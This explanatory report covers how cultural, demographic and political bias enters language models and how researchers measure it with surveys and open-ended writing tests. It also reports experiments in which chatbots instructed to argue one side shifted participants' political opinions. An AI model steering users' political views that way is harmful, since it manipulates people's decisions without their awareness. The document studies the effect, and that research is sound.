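# Cultural and demographic bias in AI models on political questions, and what transparency about their development can show

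## How the views of particular populations get into a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on language models, and people ask them political questions, such as what a party proposes, how a tax works or how to vote on a ballot measure. The answers depend on the people who wrote the documents the model learned from, the developers who chose those documents, and the other people who wrote sample answers, rated the model's attempts and set rules for it. None of these groups represents humanity as a whole, so a model's answers can be closer to the opinions of some countries and social groups than to those of others.

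Cultural bias is a systematic tendency to answer more like people from some countries or cultures than others. In the World Values Survey, people in dozens of countries rate how important it is to them to live under democratic government, on a scale from 1 to 10. The spread of answers differs between countries, and there is no correct answer. A model that always answers 10 matches a population in which nearly everyone answers 10 more closely than it matches one whose answers are spread across the scale.

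Demographic bias is a tendency to match the views of some social groups within a country, such as the young, the educated or the secular, better than those of others. In the survey data that Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) analysed in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, American men give more conservative answers on policy than American women, so a model could match the views of one sex better than those of the other. A political lean is a consistent tendency to favour one side on contested political issues.

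Much of the discussion uses the acronym WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. It began as a label for the populations that psychologists study most, which also write a large part of the internet. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) measure how WEIRD each country is by classing it as Western or not and scoring it on years of schooling, industrial competitiveness, national income per head and political rights. A country can score highly overall without being classed as Western, as Japan does.

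### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, software has the model read passages from a corpus (a collection of documents) and predict each next token, a word or part of a word. After each prediction, the software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token a little more probable. Training corpora typically contain 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the opening of an argument about immigration, it continues in one of the ways such arguments did in the corpus, most often a common one. The opinions of the people who wrote the documents can therefore enter the model without anyone deciding that they should.

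Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which answers requests. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released its training data and code along with its weights. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, the training data are pairs of answers, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the other. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the first two steps of the same recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for the first and 150,000 pairs for the second. Reinforcement learning then rewards attempts that score well on set tasks. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) note in *What Is The Political Content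 in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that Olmo 3's tasks are mainly mathematics and programming.

The ratings used in preference tuning can come from paid raters, users or another model. Developers can also shape these ratings with written rules, either by giving them to raters as guidelines or by having a model judge answers against a list of principles, the approach Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. The last influence is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the chat model receives before the user's message. It doesn't change the model's weights, and an operator can rewrite it in minutes.

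### Who writes the text, and what developers collect

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month. It omits pages that require a login, including much of social media. Common Crawl lists Google's C4, the RefinedWeb corpus behind the Falcon models and Hugging Face's FineWeb among the training corpora that others have built from its archive.

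*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares several languages' shares of Common Crawl pages with their shares of the world's speakers. The last column here is the first share divided by the second.

| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | World's speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
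| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English has by far the most pages, though German and Japanese have more per speaker. Arabic has about a sixth of the pages it would have if pages were distributed in proportion to speakers.

These figures describe what the crawler collected. Estimates for the web itself differ widely. *www state of multilingualism*, from the online language observatory OBDILCI, puts English at 20.1% of web pages and Chinese at 19.0%. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites instead of pages and puts English at 49.5% in August 2026. If OBDILCI's estimate is close to correct, the crawl doubles English's share and cuts Chinese's by more than two thirds. Common Crawl regards English as over-represented,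 and in December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to help correct this.

Language is only a rough indicator of which population a text comes from. The statistics that Common Crawl publishes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, record the main language that a program detects on each page. They don't include the writer's country, age, schooling or politics, and an English page may come from Lagos, Delhi or Ohio. Zhou and colleagues give reasons to expect a bias that language counts would miss. They say that outside the WEIRD countries fewer people can read and write, fewer are online, and AI companies have more difficulty obtaining what people there write.

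AI now writes or edits some of the text on the web, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones unless developers filter such pages out. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text was 2.2 percentage points higher among English-only pages than among bilingual ones in February 2023, and 12.7 points higher in August 2026.

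Developers then filter the crawl, removing duplicates and pages they consider undesirable, such as hate-speech forums and pornography, and decide how much of each source to use. These decisions can make the training data very different from the web. Takase and Honda (2026) point out in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* that about 90% of the documents used to train Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, were in English, compared with about 40% in Common Crawl.

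Few developers publish the share of each language in their training text, so Takase and Honda inferred it for other models. They had each base model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted the languages, assuming that the output mirrors the training text. They checked the method on Llama 2, for which the inferred and published rankings of languages agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model, where 1 would mean an identical order. The output of the other models whose weights they could download also contained a far larger share of English than the crawl.

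The text a model is trained on affects what it knows about a culture. One version of Llama 3.1 scored 30.7 on a set of Japanese questions, and its successor scored 58.3 after further training on Japanese text. Takase and Honda link such gains to the amount of computation spent specifically on Japanese. Their tests measure only this knowledge, which is different from answering as members of the culture would.

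### Who rates the answers and who sets the rules

Post-training draws on smaller and less documented groups. Olmo 3's example answers include about 302,000 from WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users who agreed to share them, so the model's practice material depended partly on who volunteered. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one, are also self-selected. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) reports on 600 conversations sampled from a million-conversation dataset linked to the site. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8%, compared with 19.4% of users, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. The sample covers one public site and cannot represent any developer's own raters.

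Paid raters may come from somewhere else. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* includes a survey of 134 data workers in Kenya, of whom 120 labelled data and 33 checked user preferences, for example in chatbots. All but two were aged 20 to 40, and 51 said they had worked directly for OpenAI. The respondents came through a workers' collective, so the survey cannot show what share of all raters is Kenyan. It does show that "human feedback" may come from young people in one country who are following a client's instructions.

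A few people at the developer can write the rules that affect every answer a model gives. They decide whether the model may state an opinion on abortion, which disputes it should treat as settled and when it should decline to answer. The system prompt also affects every answer. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) made liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots from one OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by adding instructions to each message. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a side on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none.

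### Values and facts

Aldahoul and colleagues object to the phrase "political bias" because bias in statistics is the distance between an estimate and the truth, and nobody has defined the political neutrality from which a model would depart. A model's claim about how many people sought asylum last year can be checked against the record, but a preference for admitting more of them cannot. The researchers prefer to describe the pattern of positions a model expresses and compare it with those of voters, legislators and judges. Cultural bias, demographic bias and political lean, as defined above, are comparisons of this kind and need no neutral point.

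The line between the two is easy to cross. Ceron and colleagues give the example of a text about a country's tax system, which reads as plain information until a slight change shifts its focus to the system's inefficiencies. An answer made up entirely of true sentences can still lean politically because of which facts it includes.

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 UK residents research topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants came to believe true statements more and false ones less, to the same extent in both groups. They also came to agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, again to much the same extent in both groups. A shift of opinion after using a chatbot is therefore weak evidence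 that the chatbot is slanted, unless it is compared with the shift among people who used other sources.

### Political use and its effects

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the general election of July 2024. As many as 13% of eligible voters, and 32% of chatbot users, had used conversational AI in the week before the vote to look for political information relevant to their choice. The figure was lower, at 9%, in a separate question about sources used over the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television. Of those who had used chatbots for politics, 62% considered them politically neutral.

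Use in the United States looks similar in scale. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026 found that 8% used chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Some voters also ask for help deciding whom to vote for, as NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes. Requests for information or an explanation are more common, making up 64.7% of the 248,935 political messages from users in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

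A chatbot's slant seems to change people's minds when it comes from an instruction to argue one side, but not when the model leans that way without one. Aldahoul and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 1,523 Americans, each of whom considered four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk for three minutes with a model told to argue one side, a model with a measured lean on the topic but no instruction to argue, or a balanced model, or to talk with no model. Participants then supported or opposed the proposal. Models with instructions to argue moved people towards their side by 10.6 percentage points more than models without them. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the result was precise enough to exclude the smallest effect the researchers had declared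 meaningful in advance. The average effect over all conditions, 3.5 points, comes from the instructed models.

Fisher and colleagues had found comparable movement among 299 Americans, some of it against the participants' own party. Republicans who discussed a city budget with the liberal chatbot raised education's share of the money by 5.0 percentage points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The chatbots in this study also had explicit instructions. However, Luettgau and colleagues found that GPT-4o with a prompt to persuade moved beliefs no more than GPT-4o without one, perhaps because their participants were researching facts rather than weighing a single proposal. None of these trials covers months of ordinary use, so the effect of the milder political leanings that researchers find in deployed models remains unknown.

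Knowing about a model's bias may help people resist it if they are warned early enough. In Fisher and colleagues' study, participants who noticed the bias were swayed as much as those who did not. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested a warning given beforehand. Some of its 2,144 American participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's sources, and the chatbot then persuaded them less.

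### What transparency about development comprises

Users cannot see any of the steps described above from the chat window. Transparency about development means disclosing records of these steps, and each kind of record relates to a different point where views can enter the model. Data records list the corpora, their languages and dates, the filters, and the proportions of the final mixture. Records of people show who wrote the example answers, who rated answers, where these people live, and what instructions they had. Records of rules include the rating guidelines, any written principles, and the system prompt with its changes over time. Test records give the political questions the model was asked, their exact wording, the model version, and the results.

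Test results can show that a model leans politically without showing why. To look for the reason in the training text, Ceron and colleagues had to choose three model families with public pretraining data. They could also examine the post-training data only for Olmo 3.

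## Comparing a model's answers with public opinion surveys

Most researchers who look for cultural or demographic bias give a model a questionnaire that thousands of people have already answered and compare the answers. They then rank populations by how closely the model's answers match each population's.

### The procedure

The choice of survey determines which populations a tester can compare. The World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys cover many countries. Pew's American Trends Panel covers only the United States, but it records respondents' income, religion, age and politics, so testers can use it to look for demographic bias.

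The tester copies each survey question and its lettered options into a prompt, and the model must pick one option. This is a forced-choice test. In an open-ended test, the model writes freely and a person or another model grades the text.

People's answers to a survey question are spread across the options, such as 50% "strongly agree" and 30% "agree", so the tester needs a spread from the model too. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took the probability that the model gave to each option's letter as its next token, and scaled these probabilities to add up to 100%. If a developer doesn't reveal the probabilities, a tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the spread and compared them separately, and they placed a final option such as "neither" at the midpoint of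 the scale.

For questions whose options have a natural order, their score for survey alignment on one question is:

survey alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's spread and the population's. If each percentage is a pile of sand standing on its option, W is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the share of sand moved multiplied by the number of steps it travels. W is largest when all the people choose the option at one end and the model always chooses the option at the other. All the sand then travels N − 1 steps, so dividing by N − 1 keeps the score between 0 (opposite ends) and 1 (identical spreads).

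Here is an invented question with four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree":

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | W | Alignment with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | | |
| Country A | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Country B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.60 | 0.47 |

The quickest way to find W is to compare running totals. After the first option, the totals are 70% for the model and 50% for country A, a gap of 0.20. After the second they are 90% and 80%, a gap of 0.10, and after the third 100% and 95%, a gap of 0.05. The gaps add up to a W of 0.35, so the alignment is 1 − 0.35/3, or about 0.88. For country B the gaps are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40, which gives a W of 1.60 and an alignment of about 0.47. The tester repeats this for every question and averages the results.

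The formula gives partial credit for answers close to the public's. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" scores 0.67 and a model that always answers "strongly disagree" scores 0. A measure that ignores the order of the options would give both models the same score.

It can also give vague answers a high score. A model that chose at random, with 25% on each option, would score 0.75 with country A and 0.83 with country B, a higher average than the model in the table. An alignment of 0.8 therefore means little until the tester knows what random answers would score and how well human groups match one another.

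### Three studies from 2023

Santurkar and colleagues applied the formula to 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls, a collection they named OpinionQA. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 groups within it. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

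The scores for three of the OpenAI models show how the closest groups changed with post-training:

| Group | ada (base model) | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
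| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models came closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and text-davinci-003 to liberals and people on high incomes. But text-davinci-003 matched every group worse than the base models did, including liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of about 99%. Liberals disagree among themselves, so a model that always gives their most common answer doesn't match the spread of their answers. A low score can therefore come from favoring different answers than the group does or from answering too uniformly, and a tester has to look at the spread of answers to know which. The high scores of ada, a very small model, also call for caution, because weak models often scatter their answers and this raises their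 scores.

All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. The group a model matched best also varied by topic. Text-davinci-003's answers were closer to those of liberals overall but closer to those of conservatives on religion, so an average over all topics can hide opposite leanings on individual topics.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers tested one chat model from Anthropic, where they worked, and found its answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They scored similarity as 1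 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the percentages for each answer option and ignores the order of the options, so their scores are on a different scale from OpinionQA's.

The Anthropic model's answers were also too uniform. On a question about choosing between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers more like those of people who speak these languages. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of training on human ratings and were surprised that this had little effect on whose opinions the model resembled. The groups that OpenAI's models most resembled had changed considerably after post-training, so one developer's results are a poor guide to another's.

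The third study, *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), treated an OpenAI model as one more country in the World Values Survey. The researchers asked the model each question 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, on 262 variables. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster of countries that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

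Atari and colleagues then measured, for each country, the correlation between people's average answers and the model's. The correlation fell steeply with a country's cultural distance from the United States (r = −0.70 across the 49 countries with data on distance). The model's answers were closest to those of Americans but not typical of them, since a model can be closer to one country than to any other and still be far from all of them. When the researchers reduced the survey to its main patterns of variation, the model fell among the Western countries on the two largest patterns but outside the range of human populations on the next two.

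### Wealth and the West

In *Which Humans?*, a country's similarity to the model correlated more strongly with its income per head (r = 0.85) than with its cultural distance from the United States. Rich countries are often Western, so separate correlations cannot show whether income or cultural distance matters.

In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) put 47 World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, and calculated the Wasserstein distance between its answers and those of people in 64 countries and territories. They then used a regression to estimate how each of the five parts of WEIRD contributed to this distance with the others held constant, scoring the parts much as Zhou and colleagues do. Wealth had the largest coefficient, at −0.47, meaning that a country one standard deviation richer was 0.47 standard deviations closer to the model.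 Being Western had a coefficient of −0.32. Schooling, industry and democracy made no detectable difference once the regression took wealth and being Western into account.

The ranking of wealth above being Western is tentative. The estimate for being Western only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), so its true size is uncertain. The ranking also comes from a single model, which Qi and colleagues chose over the newer GPT-4 because GPT-4 refused more often and tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer. Still, *Which Humans?* found a strong correlation with income, which supports the ranking, and a tester who compares only Western with non-Western countries could miss a bias against poor countries.

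The same study also found that the model represented East Asia and Russia fairly well. Qi and colleagues sorted the countries into four clusters according to how well the model matched them on each question. It matched two clusters clearly better than the others: one made up of the English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America, and one made up of the major East Asian societies and Russia. Psychologists often use East Asians as their non-WEIRD comparison group, and a tester who did the same would be comparing two of the better-represented populations. However, the researchers told the model which country to answer for in this part of the study, so the clusters show how well it could portray each population, not whose views it gives by default.

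The number of internet users in a country was unrelated to alignment, which complicates the idea that a country's influence depends on how many people it has online. A rating of internet freedom explained part of the advantage of rich and Western countries, perhaps because censorship keeps people's real opinions out of the training text. However, the cluster with East Asia and Russia did not have especially free internet. Both figures are stand-ins for each country's share of the training data, which the researchers could not measure directly.

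### Newer models

Later models still tilt Western, though they vary more. Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that the results were largely unchanged when the *Which Humans?* analysis was repeated with newer models and with questions in Spanish. Zhou and colleagues compared five models on the World Values Survey. BLOOM and Alibaba's Qwen were less aligned with WEIRD countries than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, but slightly more likely to give answers that conflict with human rights.

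In the broadest recent comparison, *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models in 2026. *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) explains that the magazine used questions that place people on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (an emphasis on personal freedom). Most of the models were in the self-expression half, according to a summary by the investor Tunguz (2026). A later article, *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, reports that OpenAI's models were more secular than the respondents in any country.

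A developer's home country was a poor guide to a model's position. Tunguz reported that R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had almost the same position as OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, was far from both. A test of one version may therefore be out of date as soon as the developer replaces that version.

The tendency towards self-expression goes back several years. An updated version of *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) summarise its finding that the models consistently leaned towards self-expression but varied considerably in their positions between traditional and secular values.

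Two scales leave out much of any culture. Khan and colleagues checked how well part of a cultural profile predicts the rest, using a survey that scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to authority. They grouped countries by one or two of the dimensions and compared the result with a grouping by all six. The two groupings agreed little better than chance, both for people's answers and for the models'. A model's place on *The Economist*'s map may do little to predict its answers on topics such as tax or policing.

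### What happens when the form of the question changes

The wording of a survey question affects people's answers somewhat, but it can affect models' answers far more. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed this with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option, and the website places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

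Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the propositions and the options without insisting on a choice. Even the most compliant model failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. The researchers read 100 of these unusable answers. The model gave arguments for both sides in 63% of them and refused to answer in only 6%. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that the researchers reviewed had avoided this problem by ordering the model to choose. They argue that the side a model takes only when ordered to choose is weak evidence of how it behaves by default.

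Small changes in wording shifted the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, its economic score moved left, from −1.5 to −3.2, and its social score moved towards the libertarian end, from −1.9 to −4.4. The shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Across ten wordings of the request, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a model from the French company Mistral did so on 14.

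The two models' positions changed again when they wrote freely. Röttger and colleagues asked them for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing when given options to mostly disagreeing in free writing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition. This suggests that the multiple-choice format itself pushes these models towards agreement.

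Khan and colleagues found similar problems in five more recent models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with human answers from 15 countries and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the options or by having the model reply with an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the differences between countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and these changes often moved a model's answers by more than that. A shift that large could change which country the model appears to resemble.

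They also tested preferences indirectly, by having models judge pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Models that had to explain their reasoning before giving a rating often expressed different preferences from models that gave the rating at once. The results of this indirect test, like those of survey questions, can therefore depend on how a model is asked to respond.

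Leaving out a neutral option can produce a bias that disappears when the option is included. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country and people in another, and reported that it valued lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some nationalities when it had four options and no midpoint, but when it could also answer "no preference", it did so for every pair of countries.

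Part of the instability comes from how the researchers collected the answers. Both teams ran their main tests at a temperature of zero, a setting at which a model always gives its most probable answer. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%, a trivial change of wording can reverse the answer while barely changing the probabilities or a score based on all of them. Santurkar and colleagues, who used the probabilities of all the answers, repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and with the options in a different order, and their findings held. Using a temperature of zero doesn't explain the effect of the neutral option, though, because Khan and colleagues ran that comparison at a temperature of 1, where the model's answers can vary from run to run.

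### Averaging over many wordings

If answers depend on the wording, one remedy is to average them over many wordings. Ceron and colleagues do this with the protocol from *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024). Its 239 statements come from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These websites compare a voter's opinions with the positions of political parties. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week.

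Ceron and colleagues use six versions of each statement: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combine each version with 12 instructions, which makes 72 prompts, and collect 30 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1. That comes to 2,160 answers per statement and more than half a million for one model. They average the answers on each policy issue into a score between −1 and 1. A score near −1 means that the model consistently opposes the policy, near 1 that it consistently supports it, and near 0 that its answers are split between the two.

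Asking the same question 30 times gives a good estimate of the spread of the model's answers to that prompt, but if the prompt's wording pushes the model to the left, all 30 answers share that bias. Only comparing answers across the 72 prompts can show how much the wording matters. Likewise, the 1,000 answers per question in *Which Humans?* reduce error from chance variation but not from phrasing.

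The reversed versions help detect a model that agrees with everything, but only if the tester gives the two directions equal total weight. Four of the six versions point one way and two point the other, so if all six counted equally, a model that always agreed would score 0.33 on the statement instead of 0 and would appear to have a mild opinion.

Averaging seems to be good enough for finding the direction of a political lean. Even in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, both models tested with different wordings stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten, and only their distance from the centre changed. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on a range of political questionnaires. Ceron and colleagues found that, on each issue, all the versions of Olmo 3 they tested, from the base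 model to the finished chat model, leaned in the same direction. A tester can therefore have some confidence that a model leans left on welfare spending, but much less that it leans 20% further left than a competitor, since changing a single verb can make a bigger difference than that.

Averaging across prompts does not remove an error that all the prompts share. If all 72 require the model to agree or disagree, the average cannot show whether the model would otherwise have stayed neutral or set out both sides. In Röttger and colleagues' comparison with free writing, for example, the changes all ran from agreement to disagreement, so they could not cancel out. The protocol also works less well for base models, which often don't follow instructions. Pythia, one of the base models in Ceron and colleagues' study, gave so many invalid answers that it had no statistically significant position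 on four of the eight policy issues. The study was in English only, so its results may not hold for people who use the models in other languages.

A model can also have a respectable average score without representing anyone. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) examined how models portray different countries and found that the portrayals were all similar, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension. Such a model's answers are never far from any country's, so it can score respectably, as the random answers in the worked example did. The researchers therefore propose a score that also accounts for how far a model's answers depart from the global average.

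### What a sound survey test must report

For other people to repeat and check a survey test, the report has to give the exact model version, the date, the system prompt and the temperature. Eight of the twelve studies in Röttger and colleagues' review left out the settings for generating answers, and in six of those eight, the researchers very likely asked each question only once while the model's output was partly random.

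The report should also include the full text of the prompts, with every wording, translation and order of options. It should state whether the model could choose a neutral answer and how many refusals and invalid answers each question received. If a model declines 90% of the questions about abortion and answers the rest like a liberal, a score based only on the answered questions would make it look liberal, although most users who asked about abortion would get no opinion.

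For the survey data, the report should name the survey, the years of the interviews and any weights that correct for an unrepresentative sample. The latest World Values Survey data in the studies above come from interviews between 2017 and 2022. Opinions may have changed since then, which could explain part of the gap between a country's answers and those of a model released in 2026. National averages also hide disagreement within a country, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge, so a model can be close to a country's average and far from most of its religious minorities.

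Researchers should publish an alignment score with its formula, the score that random answers would get, and some scores comparing human groups with each other. They should also give results by topic, because opposite leanings can cancel out in the total. The range of scores across question wordings and option orders is the most important thing to report. If a model's alignment is 0.80 with Germany and 0.77 with Nigeria, but reversing the options changes either score by 0.05, the test has not established which country the model is closer to.

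Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their design before running a test, as many social scientists do, because anyone who tries enough formats can find one that gives the result they want. They also suggest asking someone to try to overturn the finding by varying the method. Röttger and colleagues add that the test should resemble the way people will use the model, and that its conclusions should cover only the situations tested. A careful conclusion might read: "Asked these 180 questions in English, with a neutral option, this version gave answers closer to German than to Nigerian opinion under 68 of 72 wordings." That result would not show that the model "thinks like a German", or how it would explain an immigration bill to a user.

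## Testing the open-ended answers a model gives on political issues

People who use a chatbot for politics usually ask for an explanation, a speech or a letter to a newspaper, and seldom give it a list of options. Any slant reaches them through the text it writes. An open-ended test grades such texts, which avoids the reversals that Röttger and colleagues found between forced-choice answers and free writing. But the tester has to decide what counts as bias in a page of prose and who should judge it. Researchers and developers have decided this differently, which is one reason their results disagree.

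### From a request to a score

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) had two American and two Chinese chat models write about 60 political issues in English and in Chinese. The issues came from 13,374 news articles. American outlets such as CNN and Fox News supplied the articles about China, and Chinese outlets such as Xinhua supplied those about the United States. Software grouped the articles by subject, and the researchers picked 30 issues about each country. Those about China include the treatment of Uyghurs and Xi Jinping's approach to governance, and those about the United States include gun violence and the plan to annex Greenland. Because each country's issues came from the other country's news coverage, the list probably includes more points of friction than ordinary domestic politics would.

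The requests come from IssueBench, a collection that Röttger and colleagues built to resemble the writing tasks people give to chatbots. Lim and Röttger took 100 of its templates, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X", and replaced X with each issue. Other templates ask for the plot of a novel or the outline of a report. The templates don't favour a side, so a lean in the answers can't come from them. Combining the templates with 60 issues, three phrasings of each issue and two languages gave 36,000 prompts. Each model answered every prompt once, which produced 144,000 texts.

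Each text then gets one of six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral, mostly con, only con, or refusal. A text that calls capitalism good but risky is "mostly pro", and one that only praises it is "only pro". Having people label 144,000 texts would be slow and expensive, so the researchers used a language model, after first checking its labels against people's.

For the check, the researchers took 500 of the texts at random, half in English and half in Chinese. Two people per language labelled every text independently, and a third settled disagreements. The pairs agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 for English and 0.76 for Chinese, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Six models then labelled the same 500 texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human labels, with a macro F1 of 0.81. For each label, F1 combines how often the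 humans agreed when the model used the label with how many of the humans' uses of it the model found. Macro F1 is the average over all six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

A score of 0.81 is good enough to detect large differences, but small ones are less certain. Only about 1.5% of the answers were refusals, so a random 500 would contain about eight of them, and one sixth of the score depends on those eight. The researchers also chose the best of six graders and reported its accuracy on the same texts, which makes the reported accuracy slightly too high. More importantly, F1 doesn't show whether the errors lean in one direction. If Gemini tended to label mild criticism as neutral in Chinese but not in English, the models would seem less critical in Chinese than they are. Gemini's scores in the two languages were almost equal, at 0.809 and 0.802, which makes a large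 distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Prompt language and country of origin

Neutral answers were the largest group for every model, at between 43% and 67% of the total. The table, calculated from Lim and Röttger's results, shows the percentage of favourable answers minus the percentage of critical ones, so a negative number means critical answers were more common.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
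|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On issues about China, switching from English to Chinese made all four models more favourable, by 17 to 43 points. In English, all four were critical on balance, and the Chinese models were only somewhat less critical than the American ones. A tester who worked only in English could have concluded that Chinese and American models present China in much the same way. On issues about the United States, the model's country of origin mattered more. The American models were favourable on balance and the Chinese models were critical, whichever language the researchers used.

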